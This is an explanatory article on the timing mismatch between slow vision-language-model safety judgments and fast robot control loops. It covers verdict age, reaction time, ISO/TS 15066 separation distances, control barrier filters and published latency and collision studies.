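# Timing mismatch between slow vision-language safety judgments and fast robot control

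## Slow judgment and fast control in one robot

A robot that works near people runs several programs at once, at very different speeds. At the lowest level, a controller adjusts the motors about 1,000 times a second (1,000 Hz). At the highest level, a growing number of robots use a vision-language model (VLM), a large neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. A VLM can answer questions that older robot software could not, such as whether the object beside the gripper is a box or somebody's hand. The answer takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds. In that time, the controller issues hundreds or thousands of commands, and the arm may travel a long way.

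The semantic layer is the slow part of the robot's software. It judges what things are and what they mean for safety. Its safety outputs, such as "person present", are called verdicts. The fast layer consists of the control and safety loops that run every few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds and work on geometry, speed and force.

### One arm, four layers

Picture an arm clearing plates from a table while a person sits on the far side, finishing a coffee.

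The lowest layer is the motor loop, which reads the angle and speed of each joint and drives the motors to keep the arm on its path. *Introducing Helix 02*, the January 2026 announcement from the humanoid maker Figure, describes a learned whole-body version called System 0. This small network takes the joint states and the motion of the robot's base and outputs actuator commands 1,000 times a second. It receives no camera images, so a loop like this can detect the person opposite only as unexpected resistance, after the arm has touched them.

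A safety function compares a few quantities, typically speed, contact force and the distance to whatever a laser scanner detects, with fixed limits. It slows or stops the arm when one of them crosses its limit. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) note that the industrial standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 require force limits, speed monitoring and safety-rated stops. They conclude that learned models cannot drive industrial robots without such certified mechanisms around them. Engineers can test a safety function thoroughly because it does so little. If a scanner detects something 40 cm away, the function uses only the distance and does not distinguish a chair back from a shoulder.

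The table is cleared by a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "clear the plates" into robot motions. Many policies produce a short sequence of future actions at a time, called an action chunk, which the robot then executes. *GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on NVIDIA's humanoid model, reports that generating a chunk of 16 actions takes 63.9 ms on an L40, a data-centre graphics processor. Developers train most such policies to imitate human demonstrations, and Li and colleagues note that safety is then only implicit in the examples. The policy may well steer around a hand because the demonstrators did, but it outputs motions, with no indication of whether a hand was there.

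A VLM can judge when a robot should stop. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe Google's VLM for robots as planning the steps of a task and leaving the movement to a VLA policy. They report that it halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. But a VLM usually lacks the information in the layers below it. It works from an image that is already out of date, often with no data on contact forces or on where the arm has moved since the image was taken.

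### Published rates

Developers' own documents give a fair picture of the speeds. Figure's *Helix* (February 2025) describes a VLM paired with a much smaller motor policy, because "VLM backbones are general, but not fast". *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on Google's first models of that name, describes a VLA policy split between a data centre and the robot. NVIDIA (2026) describes GR00T N1.7 as a VLM that breaks the task into steps and a second network that turns the VLM's output and the robot's live state into motor commands. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* gives timings for both networks on NVIDIA's onboard computer for robots. Google's *Robotics with streaming* is the developer guide to Gemini Robotics ER 2.

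| System | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Helix, February 2025 | VLM at 7–9 Hz | Motor policy at 200 Hz |
| Gemini Robotics, March 2025 | Cloud model, answers in under 160 ms | Decoder on the robot, commands at 50 Hz |
| Helix 02, January 2026 | VLM, rate not given | Motor policy at 200 Hz, balance and contact control at 1,000 Hz |
| GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor, mid-2026 | VLM stage, 13.6 ms | Action stage, 17.2 ms (whole model about 40 ms) |
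| Gemini Robotics ER 2, July 2026 | VLM, at most one video frame per second | Separate VLA policy, chosen by the developer |

Some of these numbers measure different things. The 50 Hz figure for Gemini Robotics is its command rate. Going from a camera image to an action chunk takes about 250 ms, so although the robot moves smoothly, each command is based on an image at least that old.

Jetson AI Lab cut GR00T's total time from about 126 ms to 40 ms by storing the model's weights at lower precision and restructuring the computation. GR00T also drops 12 of the VLM's 28 text layers before it runs. Its VLM stage passes internal numbers straight to the action stage without composing an answer, and the VLM in Helix works the same way. The 13.6 ms figure therefore doesn't measure how long it takes to judge whether a scene is safe.

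Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a better guide for questions posed in words. Google caps video at one frame per second, and frames alone don't trigger reasoning, so the developer has to send a text prompt with them. The sample program does this in a loop that pauses for one second between prompts. If a person leans over the table just after a frame is sent, the model may not receive an image of them for a full second, and it then needs time to compute an answer. Hansen and Xu also report that the model's mean error in locating the moment of an event in a video is 0.96 s. This figure measures accuracy rather than delay, but it matters for a verdict such as "the hand has gone".

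### Why the answer takes so long

An encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language model with billions of parameters then processes these numbers together with the question. According to Jetson AI Lab, memory bandwidth is the bottleneck in GR00T's VLM stage, because fetching the model's large weight matrices from memory limits the speed.

The model then generates its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network because it depends on the tokens before it. A developer's forum post, *Real-Time Inference on Thor & RTX Pi0.5/GR00T N1.6/1.7*, gives 8.1 ms per token on Jetson Thor for a VLA policy that writes its actions as tokens, and 2.39 ms on a desktop graphics card. The developer was promoting the software that produced these figures, so they are probably favourable. At 8.1 ms per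 token, a ten-token verdict takes 81 ms after the image has been processed. Writing 200 tokens of reasoning first adds about 1.6 s. Reasoning can improve the answer, so Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (2025) describes an adjustable "thinking budget" that lets developers trade latency against accuracy.

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) presents AlphaAdj, a navigation system for a wheeled robot that gets a score from a VLM without having it write out the number. The prompt asks how strongly the robot should yield to what is in view, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system fixes the beginning of the reply, runs the network once and reads off the probability of each possible next digit. The score is the average digit, weighted by these probabilities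 and divided by ten. If 8 and 9 each get half the probability, the score is 0.85. With a 7-billion-parameter VLM on a local server, the round trip averaged 158 ms. The robot receives only a single number for the whole scene, without an explanation or a location.

Many robots cannot carry the hardware for a large model, so they have to send images to a server. The survey *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) breaks down one such cycle for a two-armed robot that needs new commands ten times a second. Of the 100 ms available, the VLA policy's pass takes 70–80 ms, and moving the images through ROS, the common robot middleware, takes another 6–18 ms. That leaves 2–24 ms for the trip to the server and back. Sharing a server adds delay because requests queue. In *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026), the baseline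 response took about 50 ms, but the median reached 505 ms in one configuration with 16 robots. Google has a smaller VLA policy that runs on the robot itself, and Parada (2026) recommends it in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* for work that cannot tolerate network latency. Developers access the same release's VLM, which judges whether a person is near, through an online service.

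### Latency, update interval and age

Developers quote speed as a latency or as a rate. Neither tells a safety engineer how old the robot's information is.

Latency is the time from capturing an image to having the verdict computed from it. The update interval is the time between the starts of two successive judgments. The age of a verdict is the time since the camera captured the image behind it, and it keeps growing until the next verdict arrives. Suppose a VLM watches the table with a latency of 400 ms and starts one judgment per second:

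- 0 ms: the camera captures image A, with no hand near the plates.
- 50 ms: the person reaches across for a spoon.
- 400 ms: the verdict from image A arrives, "no person in reach". Its age is already 400 ms.
- 1,000 ms: the camera captures image B, with the hand in view. The robot still uses the verdict from A.
- 1,400 ms: the verdict from image B arrives, "hand near gripper".

The first verdict was already false when it arrived, and the robot kept using it for another second. With a steady latency L and update interval T, the age of the verdict in use ranges from L to L + T, here from 400 to 1,400 ms. Starting judgments more often, with several in progress at once, shortens T but not L. At ten judgments per second, the age would still range from 400 to 500 ms.

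Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026), in *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, call the same quantity staleness and define it as the present time minus the timestamp of the image behind the VLM's output. Staleness has to be measured from image capture because, as *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) notes, a cloud model's result describes the scene at capture, which may differ from the scene in which the robot will act.

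On a real robot, the update interval can be much longer than the latency. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes a UR10e, an industrial arm, that executes 25 actions at 20 per second and then stops to request the next 25. The round trip took 111 ms with the fastest of four ways of running the model. Because the 25 actions take another 1.25 s, a new request starts only every 1.36 s, and the last action of each batch is based on an image about 1.3 s old. The paper estimates the arm's average rate as S/(L + SΔt) actions per second, where S is the number of actions in a batch, L the round-trip time and Δt the time per action. This formula gives 18.4 actions per second for the fastest setup, and the arm executed 17.7. With the slowest setup, which took 3.65 s per round trip, the arm executed 5.0 actions per second.

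### Same geometry, different danger

A semantic hazard is a danger that depends on what something is or how people use it, as well as where it is. For example, a depth sensor returns nearly the same measurements for a closed cardboard box on a table, 30 cm from the gripper, as for a person's forearm resting in the same place at the same height. Little happens if the robot arm brushes the box, but the same contact can bruise the forearm, which can also move at any moment.

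Chen and Chandra tested a version of this for a driving robot. They held the obstacle's position and size fixed and changed only what it was. AlphaAdj left 0.405 m more clearance to a human than to a harmless object. The controllers that used no camera images treated the two alike because their inputs were the same.

### What a safety filter does

A safety filter sits between the VLA policy and the motors and checks each command. If a command would take the robot outside set limits, the filter replaces it with the closest command that keeps the robot within them.

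Many filters express the limits through a control barrier function (CBF), written h. This is a number computed from the state of the robot and its surroundings, positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter enforces the condition

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a function that grows with h and is zero at the boundary. In plain words, h may fall, but the closer it gets to zero the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all.

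If a gripper moves in a straight line toward a stationary object at distance d and must stay at least 0.1 m away, then h = d − 0.1. When the gripper approaches at speed v, h falls at the same speed. With α(h) = 2h and time in seconds, the condition becomes v ≤ 2(d − 0.1). At 0.6 m the limit is 1 m/s, so a request for 0.5 m/s passes unchanged. At 0.2 m the limit is 0.2 m/s, so the filter cuts the same request to 0.2 m/s. At 0.1 m the limit is zero, so the gripper may come no closer.

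The example assumes an arm that can change speed instantly, which real arms cannot, and an object that does not move. If the object is a hand moving toward the gripper at 0.3 m/s, the speed limit drops by 0.3 m/s, and when the hand is 0.2 m away the gripper has to back away at 0.1 m/s.

The calculation does not depend on what the object is, so a judgment about the object can affect the robot only by changing the numbers used. Lowering the factor from 2 to 1 halves the permitted speed, and raising the margin from 0.1 m to 0.3 m keeps the gripper farther away. AlphaAdj adjusts the factor. Its controller runs at 60 Hz and sends an image to the VLM every fifth step, or twelve times a second, while the filter keeps using the latest valid score. Chen and Chandra also cap the factor according to distance and speed, so that a wrong or late score cannot make the robot move more aggressively than the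 geometry allows.

### The trade-off

So only the slower layer can tell the forearm from the box, and its judgment arrives late. Li and colleagues found this division across the runtime defences they surveyed, and they depict it as two loops. In the "Slow Reasoning" loop, which runs near 1 Hz, VLMs monitor the robot's work and language models translate instructions into formal rules. For example, "Stay away from laptop" becomes the requirement that the distance between gripper and laptop always exceed a set value. The "Fast Reflexes" loop, which they call semantically blind, runs near 100 Hz and enforces the resulting bounds on every command.

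The survey calls this conflict the safety-latency trade-off. A check that takes too long lowers the control rate and can cause the collision it is meant to prevent. But if the filter relies on geometry alone, cautious settings block harmless actions, and the robot completes fewer tasks.

The two rates are order-of-magnitude figures from a diagram, and particular systems differ. Helix's VLM, for example, runs at 7–9 Hz. The survey's conclusion that very fast controllers supply "absolute safeguards" is harder to accept. A controller can guarantee only the bounds it has, and in the survey's scheme those come from the slow loop. With the slow loop at 1 Hz and the fast loop at 100 Hz, the fast loop makes about a hundred checks against each set of bounds. If a forearm takes the place of the box just after the first check, the other ninety-nine still apply the margin for a box.

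## Reaction time, and how much time a hazard allows

The age of a verdict is how out of date the robot's information is. Whether somebody gets hurt depends on a related quantity, the reaction time, which is the time from an event in the world to the robot's first response.

### Deriving the reaction time

Let L be the latency and P the update interval (safety standards use T for other times). The camera captures one image at time 0 and the next at time P. A hand comes into view at time x, somewhere between the two. The first image does not show it. The second does, and the verdict computed from that image arrives at P + L. The reaction time is therefore

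P + L − x

If the hand is equally likely to appear at any moment in the cycle, the reaction time is equally likely to be anywhere between L and L + P, and its mean is L + P/2. In the coffee example, with L = 400 ms and P = 1,000 ms, the reach at 50 ms had a reaction time of 1,350 ms, and the mean over many reaches spread evenly across the cycle would be 900 ms.

Reaction time has the same range as the age of the verdict in use, because an event that occurs just after an image is taken goes undetected until a new verdict replaces the one based on that image.

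All this assumes that the model answers correctly from the first image that shows the hand. Each image in which it misses the hand adds another P. Requiring two successive verdicts to agree before the robot stops also adds a P. Delays add up when a signal passes through several loops, so if the VLM can stop the arm only by sending a new instruction to the VLA policy, the worst-case delay is the sum of the two loops' worst-case delays.

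### Overlapping computation with motion

*FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to VLA policies that produce action chunks. Let E be the time the robot spends executing actions from one chunk before it moves on to the next. A synchronous robot executes for E, stops, captures an image, waits L for new actions and then moves again. An asynchronous robot computes the next chunk while executing the current one. If E is shorter than L, the asynchronous robot runs out of actions and has to pause.

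| Mode | Update interval | Reaction time | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | L + E | L to 2L + E | 1.5L + 0.5E |
| Asynchronous | E | L to L + E | L + 0.5E |

Overlapping removes a pause of length L from every cycle, but the robot reacts only L/2 sooner on average. Its mean reaction time is half the update interval plus the time for one full computation from a new image. Overlapping shortens the interval by L and doesn't change the computation time.

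Lu and colleagues measured the latency of π0.5, a widely used VLA policy, on two graphics cards, with the robot executing 30 actions per second. They then calculated mean reaction times from those latencies. On an RTX 4090, the latency was 80 ms, and the mean reaction time was 170 ms in synchronous mode and 130 ms in asynchronous mode. On the weaker RTX 4060, the latency was 303 ms, and the mean reaction times were 622 ms and 470 ms, respectively.

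In both cases they set E as short as the latency allowed, and overlapping saved about a quarter. The saving shrinks as E grows. The UR10e arm in *vla.cpp* moves for 1.25 s between pauses of 111 ms. For this arm, the same formulas give a mean reaction time of 0.79 s, which overlapping would reduce to 0.74 s.

Even a modest reduction in reaction time can determine whether a robot succeeds at a fast task. Lu and colleagues trained π0.5 to play table tennis with a racket mounted on a small arm. The arm failed to respond to incoming balls in synchronous mode, and in asynchronous mode it often responded too late to turn the racket to a good angle. It hit the ball best with their own method, which releases the first action before the rest of the chunk is ready.

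### When a reaction is quick enough

The available time runs from the first visible sign of a hazard to the last moment at which harm can be prevented. For a person walking into the path of an arm, it ends at contact, and the arm must be at rest by then. So the robot prevents the harm only if

reaction time + stopping time ≤ available time

Because the reaction time varies from one event to the next, the same hazard can end well on one occasion and badly on another. Write A for the available time and T_s for the stopping time. The chance that the robot stops in time is

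(A − T_s − L) / P

where a negative result means never and a result above 1 means always.

Suppose a person steps into view 2 m from the arm and walks toward it at 1.6 m/s. The available time is 1.25 s, so if the arm needs 0.3 s to stop, 0.95 s remains for the reaction. A VLM with L = 0.4 s and P = 1 s reacts within that time in 55% of cases. Starting ten judgments per second with the same L raises this to 100%. If L is 1 s, the VLM reacts too late however often judgments start. More frequent judgments therefore help only when a single judgment fits within the time left for the reaction.

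If the person appears at random moments in each test trial, a robot that stops in time in 90% of cases has a 35% chance of passing ten trials in a row. An engineer who wants a guarantee has to plan for L + P.

### The protective separation distance

Safety standards approach the same condition from the other side. They assume a speed for the person and derive how far away the person must be when the hazard begins. The result is the protective separation distance, the shortest distance permitted between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots:

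S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers while it reacts.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while it brakes.
- C is how far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-1 incorporated safety requirements for collaborative robots that used to be in ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication.

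If no sensor measures the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, add that this holds for separations above 0.5 m, and that the assumed speed rises to 2.0 m/s below that. With a reaction time T_r, the person's share at walking speed is

S_h = 1.6 × (T_r + T_s)

The distances can be short when the robot reacts quickly. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to a UR10e whose tip moves at up to 5 m/s. The arm reacts in 4 ms (two controller cycles) and stops within 100 ms and 50 mm, which gives a distance of 0.236 m before the sensor-dependent terms are added. The arm in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reacted in 0.1 s but took 0.43 s to stop, so the person's movement during that time alone accounted for 0.85 m.

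For a VLM, the reaction time T_r has to be the worst case, L + P. If an arm stops in 0.3 s and its sensor reacts in 0.1 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m before the arm is still. With a VLM whose L and P are both 1 s, the reaction can take 2 s, and the person can cover 3.68 m.

The arm may also be moving toward the person, so the table adds the arm's travel, assuming a tip speed of 0.5 m/s and steady braking. It leaves out C, Z_d and Z_r.

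| What detects the person | Longest reaction | Person covers | Robot covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sensor | 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.13 m | 0.77 m |
| VLM, L = 0.4 s, P = 1 s | 1.4 s | 2.72 m | 0.78 m | 3.50 m |
| VLM, L = 1 s, P = 1 s | 2.0 s | 3.68 m | 1.08 m | 4.76 m |

A robot that must stay almost 5 m away from people cannot clear a table while someone sits at it. If the VLM is the only thing that can stop the arm, the arm must work far from people or move so slowly that contact does no harm.

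### Measured delays on real robots

Bricher and Müller measured worst-case reaction times with four neural networks that find people in camera images. These specialized detectors are smaller and faster than a VLM. The robot's controller flashed a light bulb, and the arm slowed to its safe speed whenever the vision software registered the flash. They tested each network for 300 s and recorded the longest delay, which occurred when the bulb flashed just after the camera had captured an image, as the derivation predicts.

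The longest delays ranged from 305 ms for a network that estimates body pose to 812 ms for one that labels each body part. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.49 m in 305 ms and 1.30 m in 812 ms. Bricher and Müller left out the stopping distance because their system slows the arm without stopping it.

Although the body-part network was the slowest, the arm tightened three screws in 22.8 s on average with it, compared with 27.0 s when a laser scanner controlled the arm's speed. The network located people more precisely than the two networks that treat the body as a whole, and the scanner required a large intrusion distance. So a slow but informative detector can be worth its delay if the separation distance covers that delay. The experiment involved one person, one task and ten runs per method, and the system has no safety certification.

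Stopping a robot can take longer than detecting the hazard. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the response time of a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, working behind a light curtain (a row of light beams that a person interrupts on entering). The curtain responds in 11 ms. Input filtering, the safety controller, the wireless link and reception on the robot add about 55 to 110 ms in normal operation. The robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 s to stop in a balanced position. It cannot cut its power as an ordinary machine does, because it would fall over, and if the signal arrives in mid-step, it has to put its foot down first.

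Ding and colleagues give a worst-case response time of about 1.1 s, including 39 ms for the wireless link. The link's watchdog, a timer that stops the robot when messages fail to arrive, allows up to 192 ms, which would raise the total to nearly 1.3 s. A walking person covers 1.76 m in 1.1 s. If a VLM with L = P = 1 s replaced the curtain, the response could take 3.1 s and the person could cover 5 m. Ding and colleagues also note that a humanoid may itself be walking toward the boundary, so its speed adds to the person's.

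### Paused and running worlds

Simulated tests of robot models often pause the world while the model computes, so a model has the same collision record whether it answers in a tenth of a second or in a minute. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this pause. They had eight VLMs steer a delivery robot along 36 routes through simulated cities with pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights. At each step, the VLM received camera images and a short text and chose one of 16 actions, such as moving 2 m ahead, turning or waiting for a second. Each VLM did every route twice in the most crowded setting, once with the world paused during computation and once with it running.

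The VLMs reached the destination about equally often in paused episodes (91.3%) and running ones (94.1%), but collisions rose from 3.31 per paused episode to 40.68 per running episode. Even with unlimited time to think in the paused episodes, the VLMs completed only 19.8% of them without a collision, hazard or traffic violation. In the running episodes, that share fell to 0.7%.

The order of the models changed as well:

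| Model | Seconds per decision, running | Collisions, paused (rank) | Collisions, running (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 31.2 | 1.22 (1) | 36.64 (5) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.7 | 2.53 (2) | 29.81 (3) |
| Grok 4.6 | 38.2 | 2.69 (3) | 78.36 (8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.6 | 2.83 (4) | 33.03 (4) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.8 | 3.28 (5) | 18.94 (1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 42.8 | 4.00 (6) | 71.03 (7) |
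| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.2 | 4.53 (7) | 20.89 (2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.2 | 5.42 (8) | 36.78 (6) |

Grok's fall from third place to last is more convincing than Inkling's change in rank. Grok also had the most collisions in the running world on average across three levels of crowding. Inkling came third on that average, and its count varied a good deal when Xu and colleagues reran some routes with different pedestrians.

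About 84% of the collisions in the running world happened during computation, between one robot action and the next. Most were with pedestrians, who follow scripts in the simulation, whereas real people would often walk around a stationary robot. The simulator can also count one long contact several times. For both reasons, the twelvefold increase probably overstates the danger.

Collisions during the robot's own actions are a better measure of the harm from outdated images. They rose from 3.31 to 6.38 per episode in the running world. The VLMs also made more decisions there, 59.7 per episode against 46.4, so collisions per decision rose by about 50%. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the prompt in the running world differed by warning the VLMs that time was passing and encouraging shorter moves.

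More reasoning led to more collisions overall. When Xu and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from each provider's default to a higher setting, collisions during actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode, but collisions during computation rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Claude Fable 5.1 took 51.9 s per decision at its highest effort, compared with 5.8 s at its default, but the distance it advanced per decision rose only from 1.69 m to 1.88 m.

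A policy can also learn to act under a delay. Xu and colleagues fixed the delay at 3 s and trained a small VLM, Qwen3.5-4B, on recorded episodes. On maps not seen in training, the trained model had 2.0 collisions per 100 m of progress, compared with 17.8 for the same model without training. Part of the gain came from longer steps. The trained model stopped to compute less often because it advanced 2.94 m per decision, compared with 0.62 m for the untrained one.

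The delays of 5 to 43 s in the main comparison are far longer than those of a VLM that only has to report whether a person is present. The simulated robot also had no fast layer to stop it or move it aside while the VLM was computing, whereas a real delivery robot would have at least a proximity sensor. The results therefore show what happens when a slow model has sole control, but they do not show how many of the collisions a fast layer would have prevented.

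### Delay combined with a shifted camera

Delay can do harm even when nobody else is moving, because the robot's own motion makes its images out of date. In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) studied this with π0.5 on simulated tabletop tasks from LIBERO that required the arm to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. They added a delay of 0 to 400 ms and rotated the main camera around the table by 0° to 60° from its position in training. They ran the same 200 episodes for each of the 20 combinations of delay and rotation, 4,000 in all. The policy always started a new computation every 0.5 s, so they varied L and held P constant.

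An episode counted as having a safety violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kg. The results table shows the share of episodes with a violation for four of the five delays.

| Camera rotation | No added delay | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
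| 30° | 7.5% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 17.5% |
| 45° | 6.0% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| 60° | 21.5% | 28.5% | 37.5% | 58.5% |

With the camera in its usual place, 400 ms of delay added 3.5 percentage points. Rotating the camera by 60° without delay added 17 points. If the two harms simply added up, the combination would produce violations in 25% of episodes. The actual rate was 58.5%. Liu and Thapa Magar call the difference the interaction:

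I = R(both) − R(rotation only) − R(delay only) + R(neither)

where R is the violation rate. Here I = 58.5 − 21.5 − 8.0 + 4.5 = 33.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 43. The result does not depend on adding rather than multiplying. If each condition multiplied the risk by a fixed factor, the combined rate would be about 38%, still well short of what they observed.

They explain the excess by a threshold. Suppose the gripper normally passes 10 cm from a second bowl. The rotated camera moves it 6 cm closer to the bowl, and the delay moves it another 6 cm. Either error alone leaves 4 cm to spare, but together they cause a collision. More generally, let F(u) be the share of episodes in which an error of size u is enough to cause harm. If the rotation causes an error u_E and the delay an error u_C, the combined risk is F(u_E + u_C). When only a few episodes have very little room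 to spare and more have a moderate amount, F gets steeper as u grows. The same delay then adds more risk when the robot is already off course.

This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment did not measure how much margin each episode had. Liu and Thapa Magar did measure how much successive action chunks disagreed, as a possible warning sign. The disagreement grew with the camera's rotation, but among episodes with the same rotation it did not predict which ones the delay would harm.

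The effect was positive in all ten tasks at 60° and 400 ms. At 60° it was already 16.5 points with 200 ms of delay, which is slightly less than the 221 ms π0.5 takes to compute a chunk on an RTX 3080, an ordinary desktop card. At 30° the evidence for the effect was weak at every delay. A rotation of 60° is severe, and even without added delay it cut the success rate from 97% to 57.5%. The study therefore provides little evidence about a camera bumped by a few degrees. The results give developers a reason to test delay and unfamiliar conditions together, since a test of delay with the camera in its usual place would have found almost nothing.

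The study covers one policy, and no person reaches into the scene, so the available time never runs out because of a person's movement. The delay is also constant within each combination, whereas real computers slow down when they get hot or share their processor, and sometimes stall. A protective separation distance has to cover the longest stall, which can only be found by timing the actual hardware.

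## How long a safety judgment stays valid

A robot has to act on the last safety judgment it received until the next one arrives. How long that judgment stays valid depends on how fast the thing judged can change, so an engineer needs to know this as well as the judgment's age. For example, "this cup is glass" will still be true next week, but "nobody is reaching across the table" may be false before the robot receives it.

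### Wrong and expired verdicts

The VLM monitoring the coffee table can leave the arm with a wrong safety judgment in two ways. It may report "no hand" when the image plainly shows one. Or it may report "no hand" correctly, but the judgment becomes outdated when the person reaches for the spoon.

Adding a second viewpoint or using a larger model reduces wrong verdicts but takes time, so more verdicts go out of date before the robot can use them. Judging more often keeps verdicts current, but a model that mistakes a gloved hand for a tool will probably make the same mistake in the next image. A change of label also doesn't prove that the earlier label was right and then went out of date. Before the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, for example, the car's software relabelled the same pedestrian several times.

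Often the robot cannot tell whether the scene has changed or its VLM has made a mistake. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) examines a robot that navigates to objects it remembers. When its VLM inspects a remembered spot and doesn't report the object, the object may be gone or the VLM may have missed it. In several of the tested conditions, the VLM's negative answers were not enough to tell which. The system therefore decides only whether to keep using the memory to direct the robot. If repeated inspections don't support the memory, the system stops using it for navigation but stores it in case a later view confirms it. As a result, the robot sometimes turns away from an object that is still there.

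The same rule suits safety verdicts. An old "no hand" verdict can stop counting as permission to move even if nobody has shown that it is false.

### From glass to intentions

Judgments about what an object is made of stay valid longest. A glass cup remains glass, so the robot can store that judgment for as long as it keeps track of which cup is which. A judgment about temperature can become outdated within minutes. An outdated "cold" is more dangerous than an outdated "hot", because the robot could hand somebody a scalding cup rather than just being needlessly careful.

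An arrangement, such as a cup at the edge of a table, lasts until something disturbs it. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) distinguishes moving objects from movable ones, which stay still while the robot watches but are elsewhere on its next visit. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) lists how long household objects typically stay in one place: a day for bread or a newspaper, one to three days for a phone or a mug, five to fourteen days for a book or a chair, and ten years for a sink. These averages are little help when a robot is clearing a table, because the robot is the most likely cause of the next change. Lifting one plate can tip the cup leaning on it. A judgment about an arrangement should therefore expire when the arm touches anything nearby, even if the judgment is recent.

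A judgment about presence or identity, such as "a hand, not a box", can go out of date within a second. A judgment about intention expires even sooner. "About to reach in" is useful only until the reach begins, and a latency of 400 ms may use up most of that time. This kind of prediction is also hard to check afterwards, because if no reach follows, the VLM may have misread the person or the person may have changed their mind.

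### Spare distance

Geometry allows a firm time limit. Take the distance between person and robot when the camera captured the image, subtract the distance needed to stop, and divide the remainder by the greatest speed at which the two can approach each other:

validity time = spare distance / greatest closing speed

The arm from the earlier example moves at 0.5 m/s and stops in 0.3 s. While it brakes, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m and the arm just under 0.08 m, so braking has to begin when they are 0.56 m apart. If an image shows the nearest person 2 m away, the gap can shrink by 1.44 m before the arm has to brake. At a closing speed of 2.1 m/s, the verdict "nobody within 2 m" is therefore valid for 0.69 s after capture.

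With a latency of 0.4 s, the verdict arrives with 0.29 s of validity left. If the VLM starts one judgment per second, the next verdict arrives at 1.4 s, and the arm has to begin braking long before then. This validity limit holds as long as nobody moves faster than assumed and the image showed everyone, so it doesn't cover a person hidden behind a cupboard 1 m away.

### The chance that nothing has changed

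If a person is 2 m from the robot, dividing that distance by their maximum speed gives the shortest time in which they could reach it. This calculation doesn't work for a judgment about what is beside the gripper, because that can change from a box to a hand with no intermediate state. The best available measure in that case is the probability that the judgment still holds.

If changes occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of a change in a very short time dt is λdt. Multiplying together the chances of no change in each successive instant gives the chance that a verdict of age a still holds:

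e^(−λa)

Suppose λ is 0.05 per second, or one change every 20 s on average. A verdict that was true at capture has a probability of e^(−0.1), about 0.90, of still being true 2 s later. In the coffee example, where ages run from 0.4 to 1.4 s, the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.93. An engineer who requires 99% would have to reject every verdict older than 0.2 s, and the arm would never move because the latency alone is 0.4 s.

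The formula also helps in choosing between a faster VLM and a more accurate one. With the same λ, about 5% of verdicts have expired at an age of 1 s. If the VLM misjudges 5% of images, errors and expiry do equal harm at that age. For newer verdicts, errors do most of the harm, so a more accurate model would help more than a faster one.

### Where the rate could come from

The simplest way to estimate λ is to count hand arrivals. If a camera over the table records 180 arrivals in an hour, λ is 180/3,600, or 0.05 per second. A VLM that samples the scene once a second will miss a hand that enters and leaves between two images, so its count will be too low.

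HiPer, a system by Canh and colleagues, estimates λ for a new object from the histories of the training objects most similar to it in appearance and size. It doesn't rely on category names, partly because the recognition model they tested assigned the exact type to only about a third of the objects. If a training object disappeared between two visits an interval d apart, the exact moment is unknown, so the calculation uses the probability that it disappeared at some point in that interval, 1 − e^(−λd).

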